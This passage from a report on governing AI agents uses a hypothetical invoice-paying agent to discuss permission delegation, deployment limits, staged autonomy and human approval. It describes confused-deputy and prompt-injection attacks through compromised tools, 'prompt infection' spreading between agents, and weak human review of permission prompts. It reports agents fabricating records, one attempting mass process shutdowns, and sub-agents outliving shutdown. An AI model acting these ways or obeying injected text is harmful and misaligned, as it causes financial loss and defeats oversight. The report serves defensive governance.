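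The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a similar example, in which an agent installs software updates and can write to almost any file on the company's devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The employee could not have deleted the logs directly, but the computers checked only the agent's permissions.

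A stricter system would check both parties:

permitted actions = actions the requester may take ∩ actions the agent may take,

where ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. Suppose the manufacturer's four clerks can view suppliers' bank details but can't edit them. The invoice agent can edit every field, so at present any clerk could ask it to make a change that the accounting system would refuse to the clerk. Under the stricter rule, the agent would have to pass on the clerk's identity with each request, and the accounting system would refuse the change.

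The rule doesn't stop prompt injection, because the requester on record is the clerk who started the run, even if a stranger's email influenced what the agent did. It is also too strict for some useful agents. A customer has no right to edit a shop's refund records, but a refund agent has to edit them on the customer's behalf. Such an agent needs its own narrow rules about what it may do for whom, for example that it can refund only the customer's own orders, and only to the original card.

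### The procurement scenario, step by step

The procurement scenario in the agencies' May 2026 guidance is also an example of a confused deputy attack. The scenario is hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how often such attacks happen, but each step is plausible. The last column of the table lists what might have stopped the attack at each step.

| Step | Why nothing stopped it | What might have |
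|---|---|---|
| **The organisation gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts** | Broad access reduced friction, and staff reviewed it only at launch | Separate agents for reading contracts and for approving payments |
| **Other agents start to rely on its output** | They treat whatever it sends as approved | A check on who authorised each request |
| **An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow** | The tool looked low-risk | A risk score that reflects what the agent could do with the tool's output |
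| **The attacker uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments** | The agent's permissions covered both | A fresh check before each such action, covering its purpose as well as the agent's identity |
| **The logs show ordinary activity** | They name the agent but not what prompted it | A log that links each action to a requester and to the data behind it |

The third step is the easiest to miss when mapping agents, because a team would naturally score a tool by what it does. An agent also reads what its tools return, so a tool that only looks up delivery dates can carry an attacker's instructions to an agent that approves payments. A tool's supplier therefore needs as much scrutiny as the most powerful action the agent can take.

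Giving the agent a verified identity would not have helped, because the attacker's requests already carried a genuine identity. Identity checks establish which agent is acting, but not whether anyone with authority wanted the action.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

Agents can give work to other agents, and some can create new ones. Coding products already do this when a main agent starts several workers to handle parts of a task in parallel. Each worker needs some access, and the simplest approach is to let it inherit all of the main agent's permissions. This gives an attacker more places to reach the same permissions.

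A safer system follows two rules whenever one agent, the parent, delegates to another, the child:

- permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent)
- expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that the child has only permissions that the parent also has. In practice, the child should have far fewer permissions than the parent, because it needs only those required for its part of the task. The table shows how this might work if the invoice agent delegated reading a day's invoices.

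| Who grants access | To whom | What it allows | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helen Osei, the owner** | Invoice agent AG-014 | Everything in its register entry | 5 March 2027 |
| **AG-014** | A reading agent | Open today's 90 invoices and return the supplier, order number, amount and due date | After 30 minutes |
| **The reading agent** | A translation agent | Open two invoices written in Polish | After 10 minutes |

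The agent that reads the Polish invoices can't pay anyone, even if an invoice contains hostile text. It can still return a false amount, so AG-014 has to compare the amount with the purchase order. Fixed fields also help, because an amount field that accepts only numbers can't carry instructions to AG-014. The reading agent doesn't return a bank account number, since the payment should go to the account already on record.

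Software outside the agents has to enforce the rules when it issues each credential. Otherwise an agent that lacked a permission could create a second agent that had it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would bar agents from changing their own privileges. They would let agents delegate without approval only if each grant has an expiry time and is recorded.

Expiry times matter because sub-agents can keep running, unseen, after someone shuts down the agent that created them, as Reid and colleagues describe. According to the register, the IT service desk stops the invoice agent by disabling its service account, but the reading agent would keep running if it had its own key. A shutdown should therefore pass down the chain automatically, with the expiry time as a fallback if the signal fails. If someone withdraws a permission during a task, that change also has to reach every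 agent below.

The record of grants lets an investigator trace an action back to a person. For each action, it should show which running copy of the agent took it, which grant allowed it, who issued that grant and what the original request was. When 20 copies are running at once, the agent's name alone doesn't identify which one acted. This is another reason to follow Reid and colleagues' advice against letting agents share credentials or borrow a user's.

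Under these rules, a parent agent has to predict what its child will need, and the task fails if the grant is too narrow. Staff who deal with many such failures will be tempted to grant broad access again, which is how the procurement scenario began. The agencies recommend "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact actions. A system issues these when the agent needs them and withdraws them afterwards. This avoids standing access, but it works only if the system can tell a reasonable request from a bad one.

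### When one organisation runs several agents

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute wrote their August 2026 study for the country's industry department. They drew on published research and conversations with companies, including insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces. The study divides deployments into three settings by how much governance the agents share.

| Setting | Who sets the rules | Why one agent would trust another | Example |
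|---|---|---|---|
| **Singular governance** | One organisation | The same organisation deployed both | A company's IT support agents |
| **Federated governance** | Several organisations, under shared rules | A contract or platform stands between them | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace |
| **Open environment** | Nobody, beyond voluntary standards | It has verified a claim, or it has no reason to | Agents that meet on the public internet |

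Companies told the researchers that they rarely connect agents on purpose, except for the worker agents that coding products create. So the study mostly describes problems that are still emerging. But agents can also affect one another through a shared document, calendar or codebase, even when no one has connected them deliberately.

Information gets lost when agents pass on work, even within one organisation. The study cites research in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination. In the study's example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text summary that omits the departure city and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had sent a form with required fields, the booking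 agent would have seen the blanks and asked for the missing details.

Errors also spread and become harder to correct. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude model looking for the list created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. This error only wasted time, but a false record that a manager had approved a payment could spread in the same way. Labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it would make such fabrications easier to spot.

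Adding more agents to check the work is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The study cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A check that relied on disagreement would have missed those errors. Agents also tend to go along with an apparent majority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If an organisation follows that advice, the agents should at least use different models and answer before they see one another's conclusions.

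Agents that serve several people can leak information between them. In one test the study cites, models summarising meetings with several parties disclosed private information in roughly 40% of cases, even when explicitly told to protect it. The most dependable remedy is to keep each person's data in a separate context, so that an agent working for one person never has access to another's information.

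Some problems remain unsolved even where one organisation controls everything. Agents that each pass their own tests can still fail together, so engineers have to test the whole system. This is hard because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, the agents adapt to one another, and the same starting point can lead to different results. Engineers can inject faults, such as a missing sub-agent or a corrupted message, and see whether the system contains them, but a simplified test may not resemble real use.

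Risk assessors usually approve a system after listing what it will do, but nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent. According to Reid and colleagues, many projects stall at this point or go ahead only after the organisation restricts the agent to a narrow procedure. One alternative is to extend an agent's role gradually as evidence builds up, as an employer might with an apprentice. Unlike an apprentice, though, an agent can't be held answerable for its mistakes.

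More data on past failures would help assessors, but companies have little reason to publish failures they caught internally. Public databases mostly record the dramatic cases, such as the Replit deletion, and miss the small, unexpected ones that would be most useful for designing controls.

### Authority across organisations

When agents from different organisations deal with each other, neither organisation can inspect the other's agent, and each organisation's logs and access controls cover only its own systems. To reverse an action, a company may have to rely on the other side's cooperation, a contract or the courts, all of which are much slower than the agents.

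Agents that use the same message format can still interpret the same word differently. One company's agent might mark an order "authorised" because a manager approved it, while the other company uses the word for any order within budget. Both agents would follow their instructions, and neither would report an error. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree on the meaning of such terms in advance, test their agents together and settle how they will resolve disputes.

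Hostile instructions can also pass between organisations. Researchers have described "prompt infection", in which injected text makes each agent pass the attack on to the agents it communicates with. Each organisation may see only a small oddity, such as one unexpected request, and have no reason to connect it with events elsewhere. Tagging every message with its origin would help investigators find the source, but only if all the companies keep and share the tags. They may be reluctant to, because logs of what an agent read and why it acted can reveal prices, customers and plans.

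Another party may also lead an agent out of the agreed setting by asking it to follow a link or continue the conversation through another service, where the shared rules no longer apply. Security researchers at Zenity Labs have shown that this can work in practice. The study's main remedy is a list of approved services that software enforces and another party's message can't extend.

A company can enter this setting without changing anything itself. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with human customers or suppliers becomes a multi-agent system as soon as one of them starts using an agent. The manufacturer's invoice agent was designed for emails from suppliers' staff. If a supplier starts using an agent for billing, the two agents will negotiate queries and corrections without any written rules for doing so.

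Delegation is hardest to verify between companies. Suppose the supplier's billing agent creates a sub-agent, which asks the manufacturer to resend a payment it says never arrived. A digital signature could show that the request came from the supplier's systems, but not whether anyone at the supplier had authorised it, whether the sub-agent's permission had expired or whether an attacker had manipulated the sub-agent into sending it. The supplier might hold a complete record of the permissions it has granted, but the manufacturer can demand to see it only if their contract gives it that right. Until companies can check one another's permissions, the manufacturer should treat such a request as untrusted text, and its own staff should decide whether to pay.

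## Turning the map into limits on deployment

Once a team has scored an agent's actions, it must decide which ones the agent may take and on what conditions. It can work through the map one action at a time, starting with the most severe. If the agent's purpose doesn't require an action, the team removes it whatever its score, because unneeded access adds risk without benefit. If the purpose does require it, the team picks the strongest limit that still lets the agent do the work, then scores the action again with that limit. It keeps adding limits until the organisation could bear the worst remaining outcome, or it gives the action back to a person.

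### Eight limits, from strongest to weakest

| Limit | Applied to the invoice agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Do not use an agent** | Clerks or ordinary software match and pay invoices | Clerks and ordinary software make mistakes too |
| **Remove the tool** | The agent matches invoices but can't schedule payments | A clerk pays because of a wrong match |
| **Allow reading only** | It looks up supplier records but can't edit them | It discloses what it has read |
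| **Restrict targets** | It pays only approved suppliers, at accounts already on record | It pays one of them twice |
| **Cap value or rate** | It schedules only so much money a day | It loses money up to the cap |
| **Delay execution** | Its payments wait until Friday | They go ahead if nobody looks |
| **Require approval** | A person must agree to a payment first | The person approves a mistake |
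| **Instruct the model** | Its instructions forbid paying an invoice twice | The model doesn't follow them |

The ranking reflects how much each limit depends on a person or a model making the right judgement at the time. The order of delay and approval is debatable. If the approver is away, an action that needs approval doesn't happen, whereas a delayed action goes ahead. But a delay is more useful when new evidence is likely to arrive in the meantime, such as a bank's warning that a payee's name doesn't match the account.

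Organisations should seriously consider not using an agent. IMDA points out that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering whether a low-value process needs to exist. If the manufacturer's largest suppliers sent their invoices as structured data, ordinary software could match them to purchase orders, and hidden instructions in an email would have no effect.

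Restricting an agent's targets is often the best compromise when it has to act. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's plan to give its browsing agent two lists for each task, one of sites it may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the second list.

### Why software is firmer than instructions

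Instructions reduce the chance that a model makes a forbidden request but don't rule it out, because the model reads them as just more text. For OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat apps, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. Users also word their instructions differently, so two copies of the same agent may follow different rules.

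Software that checks requests doesn't have these weaknesses. When the invoice agent asks to schedule a payment, the software compares the payee and amount in the request with fixed values. The same request always gets the same answer, whatever a hostile email says.

However, the software has to recognise the action. In an accounting system, a payment has its own function, but in a browser it is a button click that may look much like any other. Chrome's safeguards reflect this difference. According to Parker, software checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and the agent needs the user's confirmation to open one. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" first. Google also uses a second model to veto actions that don't serve the user's goal. That model receives a description of each action but not the web page, which makes it harder to manipulate,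 though it can still make mistakes.

Some rules, such as a ban on harmful content, are too vague for ordinary software to check. IMDA accepts using a model to check these, and recommends more monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable.

### The invoice agent's limits

Helen Osei, the invoice agent's owner, sets three limits, all enforced by the accounting system:

- The agent can't edit bank details.
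- A person must approve any payment above $5,000.
- Payments that nobody has approved can't total more than $200,000 a day.

Editing bank details was the most dangerous action on the agent's map, and matching invoices doesn't require it. A clerk now makes these changes after phoning the supplier, which takes a few calls a month. But the agent can still edit other supplier details. If a fraudulent email led it to replace a supplier's phone number, the clerk might ring the fraudster to confirm the new account. Osei therefore has to block changes to phone numbers as well.

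The $5,000 threshold is well above the average invoice of $1,500. If 60 of the 2,000 invoices each month exceed it, someone has about three payments to approve each working day. That is few enough to read properly, although the approver may not do so.

Under the daily total, a faulty agent could schedule at most 40 payments of $5,000 a day. The manufacturer pays about $143,000 on an average working day, so the limit leaves room for busier days. If genuine invoices exceed the limit at the end of a month, the rest wait for a clerk.

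### What a cap guarantees

Suppose a fault makes every payment wrong, and staff take two days to detect it and stop the agent. The most the manufacturer could lose through payments that nobody approved is:

$200,000 × 2 = $400,000.

The general rule is:

maximum unapproved loss = daily cap × days to detect and stop the fault.

This is the maximum loss, not the expected one. Osei can also work backwards from the loss the manufacturer could bear. If that were only $100,000, two-day detection would require a cap of $50,000, about a third of an average day's payments. Keeping the $200,000 cap and detecting faults within half a day would be more practical. Payments also go out only once a week, on Friday, so if a fault starts on Monday and staff find it on Wednesday, they can cancel the payments and lose nothing.

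The calculation depends on how the software counts a day. If the total resets at midnight, a fault that lasts from Monday afternoon to Wednesday afternoon can use three daily allowances, or $600,000. To limit the loss to $400,000, the cap has to apply to any 24-hour period. It also has to cover every agent that pays from the same account, or a second agent would double the possible loss.

Detection time is the weakest part of the rule because it varies with the fault. A daily reconciliation might reveal a duplicate payment the next morning, but a convincing false invoice could go unnoticed for a month, which would raise the ceiling to $6 million. The manufacturer should use the longest detection time it considers plausible. It can check that figure by planting test errors and timing how long staff take to find them.

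The rule also fails for harm that isn't measured in payments. If the agent can send 20 emails a day and the team detects errors within two days, it can send at most 40 wrong emails, but one of them could contain every supplier's bank details, and another could accept a contract worth more than the payment cap. A cap also does little to limit the harm from rejecting a job applicant or deleting a backup. When a single action like these can do most of the damage, the team needs one of the stronger limits, or approval every time.

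### Where AI companies draw the line

Browsing agents are hard to limit because they can reach so much, which makes the rules AI companies set for their own agents instructive. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

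| Action | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Make a payment** | Asks the user to confirm | Prohibited | May ask the user to take over |
| **Create an account** | Asks the user to confirm | Prohibited | May ask the user to take over |
| **Delete something permanently** | Asks, as it does for anything hard to reverse | Prohibited | Aims to ask before changing the user's data |
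| **Send a message** | Asks if it is hard to reverse or creates a commitment | Depends on the permission mode | Aims to ask first |
| **Open a website** | Asks before each new site, by default | Asks before financial sites; blocks adult and pirate sites | Aims to ask before sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |

All three companies set limits near the same high-stakes points, but only Anthropic prohibits payments altogether. In manual mode, Claude asks before acting. In automatic mode, it screens its own actions for safety and asks when necessary. A third mode skips both the screening and the asking, but purchases remain prohibited.

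OpenAI separates permission to visit a site from approval of what the agent does there. A user can allow a supplier's site permanently and still have to confirm each order. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes three settings for each action: always allow, needs approval or block. A user might let Claude read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. An organisation could record one of these settings beside each action on its map.

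These rules are a weak guarantee for an organisation. Google describes most of its safeguards as things the agent "may" or "aims to" do, and tells users that they are responsible for the agent's actions, including unexpected purchases. A company that uses such an agent should add a limit outside the product, such as a login that can't approve payments or a card with a low spending limit.

Policies on what customers may use agents for can be looser still. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) examined 21 of Microsoft's public documents and found that many critical-risk uses trigger a notification inside the company rather than a ban, and that Microsoft's guidance leaves much of the responsibility for safe deployment to customers. Firm red lines set in advance were among the less well covered topics. The study measured only what Microsoft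 discloses, so the company may have stricter unpublished rules.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The six security agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". By that standard, the invoice agent should not make payments. Their guidance also recommends controls for high-stakes actions, such as approval by a person as well as by several agents, but an organisation that kept agents to low-risk tasks would have little use for these controls.

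The two are easier to reconcile if the restriction is temporary. The agencies say they are cautious because standards and testing are immature, and they recommend starting with low-risk tasks and extending autonomy gradually. They also note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where operators need controls now.

The best argument for the agencies' rule is that it works even when an organisation's other controls fail. A cap depends on reliable detection, and a map may omit something, but an agent with no access to payments can't make a wrong payment, however poorly it was mapped. The rule also suits a small company that has no engineer to build a running total.

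IMDA lets organisations decide how much risk is tolerable once they have limited an agent's permissions and added checkpoints. The case for this approach is that risk depends more on what an agent can do than on the subject of its work. A payroll agent with firm limits may be safer than a meeting summariser that can run any command on a finance manager's laptop. Banning higher-risk uses could also encourage staff to run agents secretly, and the organisation would then have no limits on those agents.

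In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw out of the box in mission-critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. Australia's government also takes a broader view than its cyber security agency. A month after the agencies' guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) published an addendum to the government's AI standard that accepts more autonomous agents, with controls that vary by use.

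If an organisation doesn't know how long a fault would go unnoticed, its caps don't guarantee anything, so the agencies' rule is the better default. An organisation that has tested its detection and enforces the limits in software has a reasonable case for going further. As a middle course, the manufacturer could have the agent prepare Friday's payment run and a clerk release it.

### Limits in Singapore's case studies

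IMDA's guide includes an account from Dayos, which turned its scores for the severity, reversibility and ease of oversight of IT tickets into permissions. For low-risk tickets such as password resets, the agent proposes a fix, acts once the user confirms, and leaves a record for a biweekly audit. For moderate-risk tickets, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair. People handle the riskiest tickets. The weak point is the audit, which may come too late to prevent harm from a wrongly granted password reset.

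A private bank owned by Singapore's OCBC uses agents to draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth. The agents read tax and property documents, start only when a set workflow triggers them, and can't make decisions about credit or accepting a customer. They would fail the security agencies' test because the data are sensitive, even though a person validates every memo.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company, runs an agent that handles its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so a hostile message can't make it reveal them. The cap alone would not catch an agent that underpaid one employee and overpaid another.

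By default, the drug company MSD lets agents built into the software it buys act only within that software, because their vendors may not have tested how they behave in other systems. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable the highest levels of autonomy until this is in place.

Tencent's coding agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command can be permanent within a project. This spares programmers repeated prompts, but it means a single decision gives the agent lasting access. To compensate, the system asks again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

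Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much information as possible. Its public-facing agent gets a smaller set of data, and employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent reads them. However, the internal agents choose that data, so what the public agent could leak depends on a model's judgement, which is a weaker limit than a fixed access rule would be.

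These accounts are good evidence that organisations can build such limits and still get useful work from agents, but weaker evidence that the limits prevent harm. For example, Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but doesn't report how often its agent handles a ticket wrongly.

### Extending and withdrawing autonomy

In a staged deployment, an organisation starts an agent with tight limits and relaxes them as evidence builds up. The security agencies and IMDA both recommend this, but neither specifies how good an agent's record must be. A simple statistical rule can help. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a serious error, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below 3 ÷ *n*.

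After a month of 2,000 faultless invoices, the invoice agent's error rate is probably below 0.15%, which still allows up to three errors a month. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 faultless invoices, or 15 months of work. The calculation assumes that staff would have found any errors and that future invoices will resemble past ones, which may not hold if someone attacks the system. A good record can therefore justify a higher cap on routine payments, but not permission to edit bank details. Fraudsters target bank details, and these change too rarely for the agent to build up a record.

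The invoice agent went live without these limits, so Osei would first move it back to drafting.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafting** | Propose payments for a clerk to schedule | 2,000 proposals in a row with no wrong payee |
| **Small payments** | Schedule up to $1,000 each and $50,000 a day | 2,000 more payments with no wrong payee, and staff find every planted error within two days |
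| **Full limits** | Schedule up to $5,000 each and $200,000 a day | A new review before any further increase |

The second stage tests the staff as well as the agent, because the $400,000 bound depends on how quickly they detect a fault.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, expanded its use of coding agents mainly as controls became ready. In October 2025, it gave two agents to its own developers, barred them from using MCP servers and kept them away from critical systems. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a way to reach approved MCP servers from an isolated environment, and arranged for testers to attack the safeguards. It then began extending access to developers in other agencies, with outside contractors to follow.

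AI companies also release their own products in stages. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments at launch, and stopped if a task required either. It can now do both on supported sites, with the user's involvement. Anthropic has loosened one limit and tightened another. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that the early version of Claude for Chrome blocked financial sites and asked users to confirm purchases. The current version asks before opening financial sites and prohibits purchases. During the pilot, safeguards had cut the success rate of test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%, but Anthropic held back general release until it had fixed more vulnerabilities.

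A person should decide when to give an agent more autonomy, but software can withdraw it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The invoice agent, for example, should automatically return to drafting if it pays the wrong payee, repeatedly requests a blocked function or makes an unexplained rush of payments towards the daily cap.

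A new model should have the same effect, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the old record describes a different agent. IMDA recommends a full review for model updates and changes in autonomy, and a lighter one for small changes to a prompt. It also advises denying actions by default when the approval system fails. Likewise, if the software that keeps the running total for the daily cap stops working, the agent should schedule no payments until someone has repaired it.

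## Human approval and monitoring at the high-stakes points

Some limits on an agent work only if a person reads a request before approving it, notices a fault while the agent is running or finds a mistake afterwards. Few people can do this well for hours at a time, so an organisation has to choose which actions need human attention and then test whether those actions are getting it.

### Before, during or after the action

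*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), based on 17 interviews, describes at least four ways developers oversee their coding agents: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. Limits enforced by software don't need anyone's attention while the agent works, but the other forms of oversight require a person's attention.

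Unlike an approval point, live monitoring lets the agent carry on while somebody watches, often with the help of automatic alerts, and can interrupt it. Review afterwards covers what the agent has already done, either in full or by sampling. Live monitoring prevents harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the agent < time until the harm is permanent.

If the invoice agent schedules a wrong payment on Monday, staff have until Friday's payment run to cancel it, but if it sends a supplier the wrong file, staff may have only a few seconds to recall it.

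| Kind of action | Approval before | Live monitoring | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Irreversible and rare**, such as deleting a backup | Best choice | Usually too late | Shows only what was lost |
| **Very fast**, such as changing thousands of files | Approve the whole batch, not each change | Software has to do the stopping | Enough if staff can restore the files |
| **Frequent and reversible**, such as scheduling small payments | Tires the reviewer | Watch totals and unusual patterns | Best choice, if it happens before Friday |
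| **Frequent and irreversible**, such as emailing suppliers | Only for unusual cases | Software checks each message before it goes | Helps prevent a repeat |

Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about irreversible actions under the EU AI Act. They argue that if an action's irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk, a company can't rely on reviewing the action afterwards and needs a way to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt.

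A person watching a screen is of little use when an agent acts very quickly. Anthropic describes a session in which its Claude model tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A human observer would have had to read and understand them just as quickly.

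Frequent, irreversible actions are the hardest to oversee, so making them less varied helps. The invoice agent sends 300 emails a month. If most of them used templates with no free text, a clerk would need to approve only the rest.

### Pausing only the steps that depend on a held action

Nannini and colleagues warn that letting one unanswered approval request stop everything else encourages organisations to cut back on oversight. They propose that software trace the dependencies between an agent's planned actions. While one action is held for approval, the software suspends only the steps that need that action's result. Once a person decides, it checks those steps again under current conditions before letting them run.

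Suppose the invoice agent has 90 invoices to process on a Tuesday, and one, for $18,000, needs approval. The software holds that payment and the email telling the supplier when to expect it, while the agent continues with the other 89 invoices. On Thursday a manager approves the payment, and the software confirms that nobody has paid the invoice in the meantime, that the supplier's account number hasn't changed and that the purchase order is still open. It then releases the payment, followed by the email.

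The second check matters because steps can affect one another without passing any data. If the purchase order had $20,000 left and the agent paid a separate $4,000 invoice against it on Wednesday, the $18,000 payment would exceed the remaining $16,000, even though the two payments looked independent on Tuesday.

The proposal suits a structured process such as invoice payment better than an open-ended research task, because anything in a language model's context can influence its later steps. For open-ended tasks, it may be safer to pause the whole agent when it requests a severe action.

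Someone also has to decide what happens if no one answers. Nannini and colleagues want the documentation to cover the consequences of not acting, including any deadline. For the $18,000 invoice, the software could alert a deputy on Thursday afternoon and leave the payment out of Friday's run if the deputy doesn't reply either. The supplier would be paid a week late, but that usually does less harm than paying a fraudster.

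### How much review the invoice agent needs

Checking a payment properly takes about three minutes, because the reviewer has to open the invoice, find the purchase order and compare them. Reviewing every payment would take:

2,000 × 3 ÷ 60 = 100 hours a month.

The review would take 100 hours a month, more than half of a full-time job. At $40 an hour, it would cost $4,000 a month, while the agent's ordinary payment errors cost an estimated $3,000. The manufacturer would lose money on the review even if the reviewer caught every error.

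The action map points to cheaper and better uses of the time.

| What a person checks | Number a month | Minutes each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every payment** | 2,000 | 3 | 100 |
| **The largest 10% of payments** | 200 | 3 | 10 |
| **Payments above Osei's $5,000 threshold** | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| **Changes of bank details, by phone** | 6 | 15 | 1.5 |
| **Emails that don't follow a template** | 30 | 3 | 1.5 |

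The last three rows add up to six hours. Helen Osei, the agent's owner, could lower her threshold to cover the largest 10% of payments and still need only 13 hours.

Without the map, she would probably have spent all the review time on payments, because they are the most visible thing the agent does. But a reviewer could spend 100 hours comparing invoices with purchase orders and still approve every payment to a fraudster's account. Six phone calls to numbers already on file are much more likely to catch that fraud.

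The amount is also only a rough guide to which payments deserve attention. Osei could require review of any first payment to a new account, whatever its size. She could also have someone check a small random sample of the remaining payments, since reviewers would otherwise never see a fault that affects only payments below the threshold.

### What people do when an agent asks permission

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners decide whether to let an agent act. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then used the answers to design a survey. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

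Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they read nothing and only tested the result.

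Of the people asked, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they didn't expect. This supports requiring approval only for a few serious actions, so that those requests stand out.

The study relies on self-reports, and people probably overestimate their own diligence. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not apply to all developers, let alone to accounts clerks.

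Usage data are less encouraging. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A plan appears once, at a natural pause, and describes the task in terms the user cares about, while a permission prompt may show only a line of code in the middle of other work.

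Approving an agent's plan could be a better use of a person's attention than approving each step, provided that software then holds the agent to the plan. Otherwise the agent could depart from it as soon as something went wrong.

### Whether reviewers catch planted errors

An approval rate can't show how many dangerous actions people miss, because nobody knows how many there were. Researchers can measure this by planting a known number of dangerous actions among the requests and counting the ones people approve.

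Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

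The overlap between the two is also revealing. People refused only six commands that the automated check allowed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped:

937 + 6 = 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%.

Adding a tired person to the automated check would have improved the result by about half a percentage point.

The experiment probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that interrupt less are easier to sell. But the decline during long sessions fits what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated checks are better than constant approval, but points out that this one missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review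 high-stakes changes to production systems.

People did better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Yan compared three ways of giving permission.

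| How people gave permission | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve every action** | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| **A model approves some actions and passes on the rest** | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| **Set standing rules in advance: allow, ask or never** | 39.6% | 10.9 |

These participants may have caught so much more than Anthropic's testers for two reasons. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. In real work, bad requests are rare and often technical. The excess actions were also milder, and someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it.

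The standing rules did worst because participants avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions that the agent asked about. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked every excess action without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. An organisation that marks most of an agent's actions "needs approval" may be making the same mistake, because it postpones the decisions and leaves them to someone with less time to think.

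The middle row of the table shows a limit of automated filters. The model correctly passed all seven excess actions to a person, but people still approved 46% of them. Participants also felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so asking reviewers whether they feel in control is a poor test of whether they are.

Other companies use similar filters. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe one in Cursor's coding product that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. It explains each block to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue, and the user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats. The filter therefore spares people's attention, but these figures don't measure how many dangerous actions it lets through.

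### Is it enough to be able to step in?

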